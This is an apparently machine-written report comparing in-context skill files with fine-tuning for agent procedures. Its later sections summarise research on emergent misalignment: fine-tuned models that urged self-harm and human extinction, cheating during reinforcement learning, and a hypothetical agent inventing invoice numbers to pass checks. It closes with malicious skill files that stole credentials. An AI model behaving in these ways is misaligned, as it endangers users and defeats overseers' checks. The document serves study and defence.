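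The largest gap came from a set of sentences about fictional celebrities. A sentence might say that Daphne Barrington directed a film called *A Journey Through Time*. The test gave the description and asked for the name, with three other celebrities as wrong answers. The model was almost always right when it had all the sentences in its prompt, but almost always wrong after plain fine-tuning on sentences that put the name first.

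Missing knowledge alone doesn't explain the score near zero, because guessing would have scored 25 percent. The training data also described a second group of celebrities in both orders, which gave the model practice at writing their names after a description. This habit misled the model in the test, where it always chose a name it had practiced writing.

The gap was smaller in the other tests, which used nonsense words:

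| What the model read | What it had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Femp are more dangerous than glon | Glon are less dangerous than femp | Context somewhat better |
| All glon are yomp, and all troff are glon | All troff are yomp | Fine-tuning beat guessing, but context did much better |
| 2,200 short articles about 110 kinds of animals and objects | Reversed facts and chains of deductions | Context moderately better |
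| The same articles, with only one fact about some kinds | Everything else that follows from that fact | Hard for both, with little benefit from context |

The articles copied the structure of real knowledge, in which dogs are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded, but replaced the words. The model fine-tuned on them got some reversals right, perhaps because related facts let it infer the answer another way. For instance, training text that says eagles have wings makes it easier to infer that they are birds.

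Learning from context had weaknesses too. Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the articles in the prompt, because longer prompts interfered with the model's answers. When they gave the celebrities nonsense names, the model's score with context fell considerably. A smaller version of the model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse on some of the deductions when learning from context than after plain fine-tuning.

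### An invented procedure

A skill is a procedure, so an appendix to the same study that tests a procedure is more relevant here than the main results. Lampinen and colleagues invented the "derivatoid", an operation on mathematical expressions that looks like taking a derivative but gives different answers, so the model can't rely on the calculus it already knows.

| Expression | Derivatoid |
|---|---|
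| bˣ | xᵇ |
| c·xᵉ | (c + e)·xᵉ⁺² |
| log_b(x) | log_b(log_b(x)) |
| sin(x), cos(x), tan(x) | meep(x), morp(x), moop(x) |
| u × v | v × u + u′ × v′, where u′ and v′ are the derivatoids of u and v |

For sin(x) × 35ˣ, the answer is the sum of two terms. The first swaps the two factors, giving 35ˣ × sin(x). The second transforms each factor and multiplies the results, giving meep(x) × x³⁵.

In both conditions, the model saw only expressions with their derivatoids and had to work out these rules. The examples covered some pairings, such as exponentials with polynomials and logarithms with trigonometric functions, and the test used others, such as exponentials with logarithms. This is much like asking the spreadsheet agent to handle a duplicate customer with invoices in two currencies after it has seen each problem separately.

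With few examples, the model generally did better with them in its prompt than when it trained on them. Adding examples to the prompt hardly changed the score, whereas fine-tuning improved steadily as the training set grew. Unfamiliar pairings of rules were about as easy as new examples of familiar pairings, both in context and after fine-tuning. This is encouraging for building agents that combine rules, whether the skill is kept in the prompt or in the weights.

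Lampinen and colleagues call these results preliminary. They averaged the context scores over 3,000 samples, but trained on only three sets of examples at each size. Their scoring method also gave partial credit for text that matched the correct answer in the right order, although a spreadsheet with only half of its steps done correctly is still wrong. Half of the correct answer is the original expression with its parts swapped, so a model could earn a fair score without transforming anything.

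The experiment also leaves out the main advantage of a skill file, that it states the rules. A model that could read the table above would probably need few examples or none. The derivatoid result suggests that text is the better choice for a new procedure with only four or eight worked examples, and it may understate text's advantage.

### Training on the model's own inferences

Plain fine-tuning seems to fail at reversals because it teaches the model to reproduce the training text in its original order. But the same model can easily reverse a fact that is in its prompt. Lampinen and colleagues used this ability to prepare better training data, a method called data augmentation.

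The researchers had the model generate inferences from the training text in two ways. It rewrote single sentences, for example turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips." It also read the whole collection, then looked at one document again and wrote down what followed from it in light of the others. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the original text together with these inferences. This worked about as well as putting the sentences in the prompt on the celebrity test, and better on many of the tests with the 2,200 articles. The model no longer had to infer the reversed facts, because it had been trained on them directly.

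The method costs more before training starts. If each article has about 200 tokens, the collection has 440,000, and the model must read it 2,200 times, once to draw inferences for each article. Reading those 968 million tokens would cost about $3,900 on Claude Opus 5.5 without caching. Because the instructions put the shared collection first, a cache could cut the cost to about $200. Cheap prompt caching therefore lowers the cost of preparing a skill for training as well as the cost of using long contexts.

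For the spreadsheet procedure, having the model generate 500 tokens of consequences in each of a thousand calls would cost about $11. The model might work out what to do when a duplicate customer also has a missing invoice number, or how to explain why an account has disappeared. Checking these inferences would cost far more, because someone at the company would have to read them, and any mistake that person missed would become part of the training data.

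Augmentation was much less successful with derivatoids. Before each answer in the training data, the researchers added a short remark naming the types of function involved, such as an exponential multiplied by a trigonometric function. These remarks improved fine-tuning more with eight examples than with four. They came from a program that always named the types correctly. When a language model wrote the remarks, the improvement was smaller or absent, although the researchers hadn't refined its instructions.

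Placing the remark after the answer didn't help as much either. This suggests that the benefit came mostly from having the model identify the problem before solving it, and less from anything it learned in training. A skill file can get the same effect with one line that tells the agent to say what kind of case it has before acting. There is good evidence that augmentation makes up for the weakness of fine-tuning on facts, but little evidence that it does so on procedures.

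### When fine-tuning generalizes better

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, found that fine-tuning works better than in-context learning on cases that resemble the training data. They invented languages with no meaning. In one, the valid strings are series of digits that follow a hidden grammar. For example, one building block of the grammar can become 31 or 123, and larger blocks contain smaller ones in certain orders.

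The researchers tested 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. Each model received valid strings, either in its prompt or as training data, with no instructions. They then checked whether the model assigned higher probability to new valid strings than to strings with a single error. Their measure, AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

With enough training examples, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.78 across model families. Most models also scored higher with fine-tuning when both methods used the same number of examples, and the gap grew as examples were added. In a few models, including Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, learning from context did nearly as well.

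Fine-tuning's advantage disappeared when the researchers changed between one and five rules of the grammar and tested the models on strings from the altered languages. The two methods did about equally well, and both succeeded only with the language closest to the original. On an ordinary English task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, fine-tuning did better even on examples unlike the training data. Ghosh and colleagues give less weight to that result because the models may already have been trained on the test data.

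An altered grammar is a strange test of generalization for deciding where to keep a skill. It resembles asking the spreadsheet agent to recognize correct work under next year's rules without telling it what has changed. No one should expect a trained agent, or one with the old procedure in its prompt, to manage that. If the company kept the procedure in a skill file, it would edit the text when the rules changed.

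The study also found that learning from context depended heavily on the symbols in the strings. It worked worst when the strings used tokens the model had barely seen before, while fine-tuning held up better. This fits the trouble Gemini had with nonsense names. A company whose procedures are full of unusual codes may therefore benefit less from keeping them in the prompt than one whose procedures are written in ordinary English.

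### Why the two studies can both be right

The models had different work to do. Lampinen and colleagues asked a model to draw conclusions from statements, while Ghosh and colleagues asked it to find a pattern in many examples that nobody had described. A theory by Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, helps to explain why the difference matters. They measure what a model learns by how many bits it saves when it predicts new cases. On average,

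saving = information stored + prior repair − decoding loss

The first term is the information in the model's memory about the new cases. The second is the benefit of correcting the model's general expectations, such as what form an answer should take. The last is the loss from using its memory poorly. The equation holds whether the memory is a KV cache or a set of trained weights.

As long as a text fits in the context window, the KV cache keeps all its information. Training on the same text can't store more, so it can only recover what the model loses by using its context poorly. That loss was probably small when Gemini looked up a celebrity and large when a 7-billion-parameter model had to find a grammar in rows of digits, so fine-tuning probably had much more room to help in the second case.

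Chlon and Huang found that this loss was at least 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token for GPT-2, a very old model, but they did not measure it for a current one. Newer models use long prompts far better, so training should have less to add. But the limit applies only when both methods learn from the same data, so it does not cover reinforcement learning, which also learns from a score.

### Many worked examples in the prompt

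Long context windows make it possible to give a model hundreds of worked examples without training it. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adding more examples when each one includes the reasoning behind its answer. On classification tasks, such as assigning a bank customer's question to a category, accuracy rose steadily with more examples. On mathematics, ordinary models gave unstable results and often got worse as examples were added, while models trained to reason before answering improved. Qwen3-14B solved 66.2 percent of geometry problems with 16 examples and 73.1 percent with 128.

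To test whether the models were using the procedures in the worked solutions, Chung and colleagues kept every question and answer but replaced all the solutions with the same one. With 16 examples, this made almost no difference. With 128, Qwen3-14B's score fell from 73.1 to 70.6 percent, and the smaller Qwen3-8B's fell from 67.0 to 65.8. The scores are consistent with a test of 479 problems, which would make the drops 12 and 6 problems. The researchers take the drops as direct evidence that the models absorb procedures from examples. But Qwen3-14B also gained 3.5 points from extra examples whose solutions almost never matched their questions, so about half of its improvement had some other cause.

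The best choice of examples also depended on the task. On sorting tasks, the examples most similar to the new question worked best. On reasoning tasks, similar examples did worse than dissimilar or unselected ones, because two questions on the same subject can need different methods. Giving the spreadsheet agent past sheets from the same customer might therefore mislead it if those sheets had different problems. The order of the examples also mattered more as their number grew.

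GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the study, did no better on geometry with 128 examples (75.8 percent) than with 16 (76.0 percent), although extra examples did help it answer questions about detective stories. A strong model may already know the methods that geometry examples teach. This favors a short written procedure, perhaps with a few examples of the company's own conventions, over a prompt filled with past work.

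### Imitation and reinforcement learning

The comparisons by Lampinen and Ghosh used training by imitation, and reinforcement learning may generalize differently. Chu and colleagues made an influential case for this in 2025, using tasks such as an arithmetic card game and navigation. On cases unlike the training data, imitation training lowered performance by 8 to 80 percent, while reinforcement learning raised it by 3 to 61 percent, according to *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026). Many researchers concluded that models memorize when trained by imitation and generalize when trained by reinforcement learning.

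Later work has weakened that conclusion. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that Chu and colleagues trained without long worked reasoning, and that other comparisons stopped training early. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case where imitation with varied prompts and written reasoning generalized better than reinforcement learning.

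The amount of data may explain much of the difference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at each task, while imitation often uses far fewer examples. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, matched the amounts of data on Qwen models. Imitation generalized much better when it used as many correct attempts as reinforcement learning did, and it generalized as well as reinforcement learning when they matched the total number of attempts. It did even better with a careful mixture of data from different sources.

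These studies mostly concern reasoning problems whose answers a program can check. For a company, they suggest that the variety and number of examples matter more than the choice of training method. They also show why a poor result from one fine-tuning run is weak evidence against training. A company with 50 clean transcripts should expect the model to learn narrowly, while one that can generate and check thousands of varied sheets may get a skill that generalizes well.

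Training can also affect how much a model later learns from its prompt. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, model this as a gate that selects either a prediction from the context or one from the weights. In their analysis, the ability to learn from context can appear during training and later fade, depending on the data. They produced similar effects in a full language model by fine-tuning it on different collections of prompts. This may partly explain why some SkillCore models stopped opening skill files after being trained to work without them.

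### When a trained habit spreads too far

Generalization from fine-tuning can also be unwelcome. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then behaved badly on questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

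The apparent purpose of the training examples mattered a lot. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that most of the effect disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would give such code to an unsuspecting user.

Estimates of how common the effect is vary widely. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original rate was 20 percent on eight questions chosen for their interesting answers, but 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. Of 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both training runs. Both have more than 200 billion parameters, so small models may be a poor guide to the risk.

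In those experiments, the models usually learned the coding task before their behavior changed more broadly. At the last checkpoint without measurable misalignment, they had learned 93 percent of the task on average, so stopping early would have avoided most of the problem. But stopping early may not remove it, since the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one under hostile prompts. *Conditional misalignment* reports a similar weakness in other remedies, such as mixing in good examples or training on good behavior afterward. The models passed the usual tests but misbehaved again when a prompt resembled the original training data.

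Researchers disagree about how far emergent misalignment reaches and why it happens. Soligo and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that general misalignment is more stable than a narrow version and fits the training data better, which would explain why models learn it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the effect to a persona already in the model. Suppressing that persona during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero.

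Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that fine-tuning switches a model to a generally evil persona. They found that the fine-tuned model misbehaved less on test questions that were farther from the training data in the original model's internal representation. The correlation between distance and misbehavior averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Presenting the same content as code instead of advice cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5 percent. On this view, a bad habit learned from spreadsheet work would spread mainly to similar work, such as preparing invoices or financial reports.

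*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that even fine-tuning on good conduct in one setting made four models behave worse in a related setting. In one privacy test, the rate of bad answers reached 31.2 percent. The harm was limited to subjects close to the training data and didn't spread to general conduct.

Few companies would train an agent on anything as plainly bad as hidden security flaws, but records of past work can contain lesser misconduct. Suppose clerks sometimes made up an invoice number so that a sheet would pass an automatic check. Training on those sheets could teach the agent to make up invoice numbers or, more generally, whatever a check requires. Nobody has measured how often such mild examples cause broad changes in behavior. If the company instead wrote its procedure down, an instruction to make up invoice numbers would be easy to notice.

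Methods for confining trained behavior to its intended context are improving. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained 120 models in 15 contexts and found that a habit spreads widely when training changes the model's shared, default persona, and less when it changes a persona tied to one context. By penalizing changes to the shared persona, they cut cheating during reinforcement learning from 42–55 percent to at most 0.2 percent and kept the gains in accuracy.

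### When text in the prompt has the same effect

A prompt can also change how a model behaves outside the task at hand. Schreiber and Goldstein report that, in the first study of this kind, examples of bad medical and security advice in the prompt produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions 2 to 17 percent of the time. Insecure code in the prompt did not have this effect, although fine-tuning on insecure code did.

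How a model generalizes from examples in its context depends heavily on how the prompt presents them. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports. When the advice appeared as documents to consult, less than 1 percent of the model's answers to a broad set of questions were misaligned. When the same advice appeared as the assistant's earlier answers, with space for another, the rate was 30 to 32 percentage points higher. Adding an instruction to continue in the style of the documents raised the rate for the document prompt from zero to 68 percent.

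A skill file is a document, but the agent is supposed to follow it, so it's closer to the second kind of prompt than an ordinary reference text is. How a skill enters the conversation may also matter, since SKILL.md often arrives as a tool's output. When Liu and colleagues told the models to follow such output, Gemini copied bad conduct from it as readily as from earlier answers. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers less than 2 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent when its own earlier answers contained bad financial advice.

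Liu and colleagues found no effect in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5, so many current agents may be at little risk from this. In the affected models, a system message labeling the material as untrusted evidence reduced the rate from 40–56 percent to zero. A company can't label a whole skill as untrusted and still expect the agent to follow it, but it can label bad examples inside the skill as mistakes to avoid.

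Harmless text in a prompt can change a model's behaviour. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues filled the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B with innocent biographical facts about Hitler, written as first-person answers. After about ten facts, the model began to identify as Hitler, and its alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. On a wider set of 38 questions, the score fell from about 91 to 74. Three other datasets, about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, came from a study of similar effects in fine-tuning, but they caused almost no change when placed in the prompt. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the effect occurs only when the facts point to a character the model already knows well.

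They also tested whether text in the prompt can correct a trained persona. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same biographical facts and then put ordinary assistant answers in its prompt. Those answers recovered 68 percent of the lost alignment when the model had made two passes through the training data, but only 14 percent when it had made five. A company that trains a habit thoroughly may not be able to override it later with an instruction in a file.

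### Applying these results to agents' skills

None of these experiments trained an agent on a skill file and then gave it unfamiliar work. Most tested facts, single answers or strings of symbols, while a skill may involve 20 model calls and feedback from tools. The reversal problem may also be less serious for skills than for facts, because methods such as SIRI train on an agent's actions instead of the text of its instructions, and most procedures run in one direction, from a situation to an action. The problem still matters when someone asks the agent to explain or undo its work.

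Within those limits, the results favor keeping a skill in context as text when it consists of stated rules that the agent must combine, explain or apply to unusual cases. Examples include a refund policy with many exceptions and the part of the spreadsheet procedure that deals with conflicting records. Lampinen and colleagues' model was weaker at using its context than current models, so the advantage of text could now be larger. Text is also safer for a new procedure with only a few worked examples, because they provide little training data for plain fine-tuning.

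Training looks better for skills that consist of a pattern in hundreds of similar cases, especially if nobody can state the pattern. The clerk's knack for matching supplier names is one example, and reading a company's unusual product codes may be another. The case for training is stronger with small models, which often make poor use of their prompts. A company could train such a skill and keep the surrounding rules in a file. The agent would then recognize a likely match from its training and look up what to do about it in the file.

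Fine-tuning deserves more caution when a skill involves questionable conduct in a legitimate setting. A security team may want an agent to write attacks against the team's own systems, and a training department may want one to play a dishonest customer. Fine-tuning on many such examples could change how the agent behaves elsewhere, particularly if the examples leave out the reason for the conduct. A skill file can include the reason, and the agent loads the file only for that work. If a team does fine-tune, the security-course result suggests keeping the reason in every training example, and the work on hidden misalignment suggests testing the finished agent with prompts that closely resemble the training data.

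## Changing, removing and checking a skill

Suppose the spreadsheet company moves to a new billing system that closes old accounts. The agent has been merging duplicate customers under the older account number, and from March 1 it must keep the newer one.

If the procedure is in SKILL.md, the finance manager who made the rule can edit the line. Version-control software shows the old and new wording side by side, a colleague approves the change, and someone tests the agent on a few past sheets with duplicates. This might take two hours, mostly for testing. A session that is already open will keep the old text in its context.

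If the rule is in the weights, the manager has to explain it to someone who can train models. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide recommends starting with 50 well-made examples and setting up tests before training anything. The company could make these examples by redoing the merges in 50 past sheets. It would also have to correct or discard every older training example that follows the old rule, or the model would learn that rule again in the next training run. Training takes minutes or hours, but preparing and checking the examples could take days.

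| | Skill file | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the change | The finance manager | Someone who can train models, with the manager checking the examples |
| What they change | One line, and any example or script that follows the old rule | The training examples or scoring program, then the weights |
| What they retest | Mainly sheets with duplicates | All six rules and some unrelated work |
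| How they undo it | Restore the earlier file | Restore the earlier weights, losing anything learned since |

A LoRA adapter that holds only this procedure is easier to remove than to edit. Detaching it restores the original model exactly, but the company also loses the five rules that are still correct.

### Checking that the old rule is gone

Programmers have a similar problem when a software library replaces a function and a model keeps writing the old one. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested eight ways of removing such habits from three small code models, using more than 7,000 cases from eight Python libraries. The aim is to push the probability that the model completes a piece of code with the outdated function toward zero, without dictating which valid completion replaces it. That freedom would matter to the spreadsheet company too,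 because the right response to a duplicate is sometimes to stop and ask, and a model trained to write the newer number every time might stop asking.

The researchers define three checks that also apply to spreadsheets. The model should drop the old behavior on the training cases, drop it on new cases where the original model would have shown it, and handle unrelated work as before. The researchers kept a test case only if the original model had used the outdated function in at least one of five attempts. The company should filter its test sheets the same way, because a sheet that the old agent would have merged correctly by chance can't show whether the new agent has changed.

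No method did well on everything. Some suppressed the outdated functions strongly but disrupted other coding, while others disrupted it less but also suppressed less. The best compromise was Gradient Difference, which trains against the unwanted examples while training normally on examples worth keeping. Functions that libraries retired after a model's training data ended were much harder to remove, perhaps because all the code the model had seen treated them as current. The company's old rule would be in the same position, since every example was right when the company trained on it.

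Removing a whole skill is also a matter of degree. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) cut performance on the target skill by more than 80 percent in most tests, while other skills lost less than 10 percent. After a cut of that size, a model that had solved 90 percent of the problems could still solve up to 18 percent.

A skill that seems gone can return. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that later fine-tuning on harmless data can bring back content that a model had apparently forgotten. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026), models that could no longer recall an answer found it again once they had tools. The spreadsheet agent might recover its old way of handling duplicates by copying it from last year's cleaned sheets.

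Testing can only set an upper bound on how often the agent still follows the old rule. If the agent merges duplicates correctly in 300 varied test sheets, the company can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate on similar sheets is below 1 percent. This is true whether the company edited a file or retrained the weights. But a person can also read the edited file to confirm its instructions, which gives them good reason to expect the right behavior before running any test.

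### When new text meets an old habit

Deleting a rule from SKILL.md removes it only from that file. The rule may still be in a worked example, a script, or the notes that some agents keep between sessions. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test for conflicts between memory and skill files, in which an agent's memory holds a user's shortcut and SKILL.md prescribes the standard workflow. Conflicts over permissions are more serious. For example, a user may have told the agent never to email clients after 5 p.m., while a customer-service skill requires an immediate reply at any hour.

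Documents the agent looks up can also interfere with a skill. In an example from *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026), the skill calls for a vegan recipe and the retrieved text describes ordinary tiramisu. The study found that models used retrieved text well when it agreed with the skill, but conflicting details could make them depart from the procedure. A company that changes a rule should therefore search everything the agent can read for copies of the old one.

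The habit may also come from the model's training. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) told 11 models about 270 recent changes to Python libraries and asked for code that used them. With only a short description of the change, the models adopted it at least partly in 74.64 percent of cases, and the code ran in 42.55 percent of those cases. Full documentation raised the share that ran to 66.36 percent. Having the models check and revise their code helped further.

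These results are weaker evidence of persistent habits than they might seem. When the models failed to adopt a change, they used the old function in 16.4 percent of cases and left out the required function in 42.1 percent. Many of the changes were new functions, so there was no old habit to overcome. The models were also small or old, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, and current ones probably follow documentation better.

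A general-purpose model has no trained preference for older or newer account numbers, so it should readily follow the company's new rule. A rule that goes against common practice, such as an unusual date format, needs more testing. The experiments with a trained persona suggested that the hardest rule to override is one the company itself trained into the model.

### Learning one task after another

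A company makes many changes over the years, and each can disturb what the agent learned before. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of updating an agent, using the same small model, Qwen3-8B, and the same sequences of tasks for each.

| Family | Methods | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Text | GEPA, ACE | A prompt, or a playbook of short entries |
| Supervised training | SFT, SDFT | All the weights |
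| Reinforcement learning | GRPO, SDPO | All the weights |
| Compressed context | Cartridges, In-place TTT | A small trained cache, or temporary changes to some weights |

SFT is ordinary training by imitation. SDFT is a form of distillation in which the teacher is the model from after the previous task, so each update also pulls the model back toward its earlier behavior. The study also groups SDPO with distillation. SDPO learns from pairs of better and worse answers by the previous model.

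In the first sequence, the model learned to use tools, then answer questions about financial reports, and then answer biology questions, with 500 training examples for each. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40 percent, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after GEPA revised the prompt for biology. The same happened with ACE, but to a lesser degree. Only SDFT finished at or above the untrained model's score on all three subjects, and compressed context added little.

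The text methods did worse partly because each stage revised the previous stage's prompt or playbook. A company that keeps separate skill files would add a biology file without changing its finance file. It could also restore the exact finance prompt without losing the biology version. The experiment is good evidence against letting an optimizer keep rewriting one long prompt, but weaker evidence against a library of skills.

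A second sequence tested replacement, which is closer to the company's new rule. The researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and drew 500 changed facts from each interval. They tested the model on 50 changed facts per interval and on 50 facts that had stayed the same. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, reaching 0.24 in the last interval on a scale from 0 to 1, but its score on the stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT did worse. Its score on the stable facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, and it learned the new ones poorly. GRPO did best among the methods that change weights, with an average gain of 1.6 points on the changed facts.

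Much of the apparent damage came from the test, in which some "changes" were only new formatting and nearly correct answers got no credit. When the researchers removed such cases and allowed partial credit, the models retained the stable facts under every kind of training they discuss. SFT and SDFT still failed to learn the changed facts, while SDPO and GRPO reached about 0.22, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. After these corrections, the finding that distillation resists replacing old facts is therefore better supported than the finding that it corrupts others. GEPA's lead should also be treated with some caution, because GEPA chose its prompts by their scores on the validation set of changed facts.

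In the third sequence, the model had to predict from a company's annual report whether its stock would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Training went year by year from 2015 to 2020. The text methods fitted past years and did worse on later ones, and GEPA mostly added generic advice about reading financial reports. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62 percent. Each year had only 50 test reports, so a single year's score could be off by 14 points.

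Both text playbooks and training helped agents carry out linked steps in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. An ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 percent. Training an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a stronger agent raised its success from zero to 40 percent. Because the models differ, these gains don't show which method is better.

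Each round of training took less than an hour on eight H100 chips, which comes to less than $40 at $5 per chip-hour. For a model this small, computing is therefore a minor part of the cost of changing a rule.

### Skills that remain but are out of reach

In *When Skills Remain but Access Fails*, Qiu, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how learning a new skill affects one a model has already been trained on. They divided 100 skills for automating tasks into five families, such as daily life, speech and image work, and trained Qwen models on one family after another. An answer counted as correct only if the whole workflow was right, including every tool, value and link between steps.

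After training on the speech family, the models completed 77 to 84 percent of its tasks, depending on the method. Within ten steps of training on the next family, success on the speech tasks fell to zero for models trained with imitation, GRPO or SKILL0, which withdraws skill text in stages.

The speech skills were still there, however. When Qiu and colleagues added the name of the correct skill to each request, a model that had failed all 408 speech tasks completed 69.85 percent of them. Given the same names, the original, untrained model usually picked the right skill but never produced a correct workflow, so the recovery isn't explained by the name being part of the required answer. With a wrong name from the same family, the trained model completed only 6.86 percent of the tasks, and with random text it completed none.

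The researchers distinguish access to a skill from the ability to carry it out. During the new training, every correct answer uses skills from the new family, so the model probably learns to use them whatever the request says. For a while it can still carry out the older procedure, but an ordinary request no longer triggers it. Further training often damages that ability too. Over the first 20 steps, success with the correct name fell from about 77 to 59 percent for imitation and from 85 to 58 percent for GRPO. Lower learning rates only delayed the switch, and none let the model keep the old family while properly learning the new one.

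If the company trains its agent on new work and the old merging procedure seems to disappear, a user may still bring it back by mentioning it by name. Tests for removal should therefore include requests that name the old skill.

Qiu and colleagues' remedy, Factorized Skill Memory, trains a separate LoRA adapter for each family and then freezes it. A simple text classifier picks one adapter for each request, and only the classifier keeps changing as new families arrive. The table gives average success after all five families have been added.

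| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Untrained model with descriptions of all the skills in its prompt | 34.1% |
| Three older methods for limiting forgetting | 12.0–15.3% |
| Progressive-LoRA, the best earlier method that keeps no old examples | 51.6% |
| Factorized Skill Memory | 66.0% |
| The same adapters, with the right one always chosen | 71.8% |
| Continued training that includes 100 old examples per earlier family | 67.9% |

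The classifier chose correctly 93.38 percent of the time. The five adapters together take up about 146 MiB, and the model runs only once per request. The comparison with skill text is less informative, because much of what the adapters learned was the strict output format, which the untrained model had not practiced.

Mixing in a few old examples worked slightly better than the new method and needs no classifier. A company that trains skills into weights should therefore keep its old training data and correct it whenever a rule changes. Another advantage of separate adapters is that retraining one leaves the others untouched. But each adapter in this study held between nine and 40 skills, so changing one skill could still disrupt the others in the same adapter. The benchmark also had no requests that needed skills from two families, though someone may well ask the spreadsheet agent to clean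 a customer list and then draft emails to the customers on it.

### When the base model is retired

A skill trained into a model's weights lasts only as long as that model is available. OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning. It closed the service to new users in May 2026 and, on July 2, to organizations that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can't start training jobs after January 6, 2027. On January 14, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, along with every fine-tuned version of them.

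Suppose the spreadsheet company had trained its procedure into GPT-4.1 and the finance manager announced the new rule on January 10. The company could no longer retrain the model, so it would have to put the correction in the prompt for the four days before the model was shut down. OpenAI announced these shutdowns on October 14, three months ahead, although its policy promises at least six months' notice for generally available models. It recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but self-serve customers won't be able to train the procedure into that model. Neither the timetable nor the notice added to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) gives a reason for closing the fine-tuning service.

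Text stored with a provider can also become unavailable. OpenAI set a shutdown date of November 30, 2026 for the reusable prompts that customers kept on its platform, and advised them to copy the text into their own code. Customers can't copy a skill out of GPT-4.1's weights, but they can keep the training examples and use them elsewhere.

Companies can still train models elsewhere. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) reports that Google offers managed fine-tuning of Gemini and Amazon offers it for Claude. Microsoft documents LoRA fine-tuning in its Foundry service. Open-weight models give a company the most control, because it can keep a copy of the weights and run them for as long as it likes. Companies such as Fireworks AI sell training for these models.

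A company that holds the weights can't be forced to retire its model, but the model can still fall behind newer ones. When a better base model appears, the company must train the skill again or stay with the old model. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of the software company Arize, who sees a split between a few companies, such as Cursor, that train more than ever and a majority that improve prompts, tools and tests instead. Sawers writes for Tessl, which sells tools for reusable skills and so benefits when companies choose not to train.

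### Malicious skill files

An agent that follows written instructions will also follow harmful ones. In February 2026, attackers put fake productivity skills in ClawHub, a public registry, to steal users' login details. *SkillGate* (2026) reports 1,184 malicious packages in this campaign, while *SKILLLITE* (2026) reports more than 800. Both say these made up roughly 20 percent of the registry, which suggests that the two papers counted at different times or in different ways.

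Broader surveys found far fewer deliberate attacks. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study that tested the behavior of 98,380 skills from community registries and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630. Careless or risky skills are much more common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces that don't require a security review. Of the skills it examined, 13.3 percent had weaknesses that could leak data, and 11.8 percent had weaknesses that could give a skill more access than it should have. Such counts include some false alarms, since a skill written for security testing may contain the same commands as an attack.

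These figures describe public skills that people download. The spreadsheet company's own procedure is much safer, as long as only a few people can edit it. If the company installs outside skills, it should have someone read the instructions and scripts, keep a fixed copy, and review each update before it reaches the agent. Reviewers can still miss a command that an attacker has hidden in a long or deliberately obscure script.

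Reviews also go out of date. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, recommends testing a skill before reuse, retiring it when a newer one replaces it, and restoring the old version if the new one causes harm. It found that almost no system rechecks a stored procedure when reusing it.

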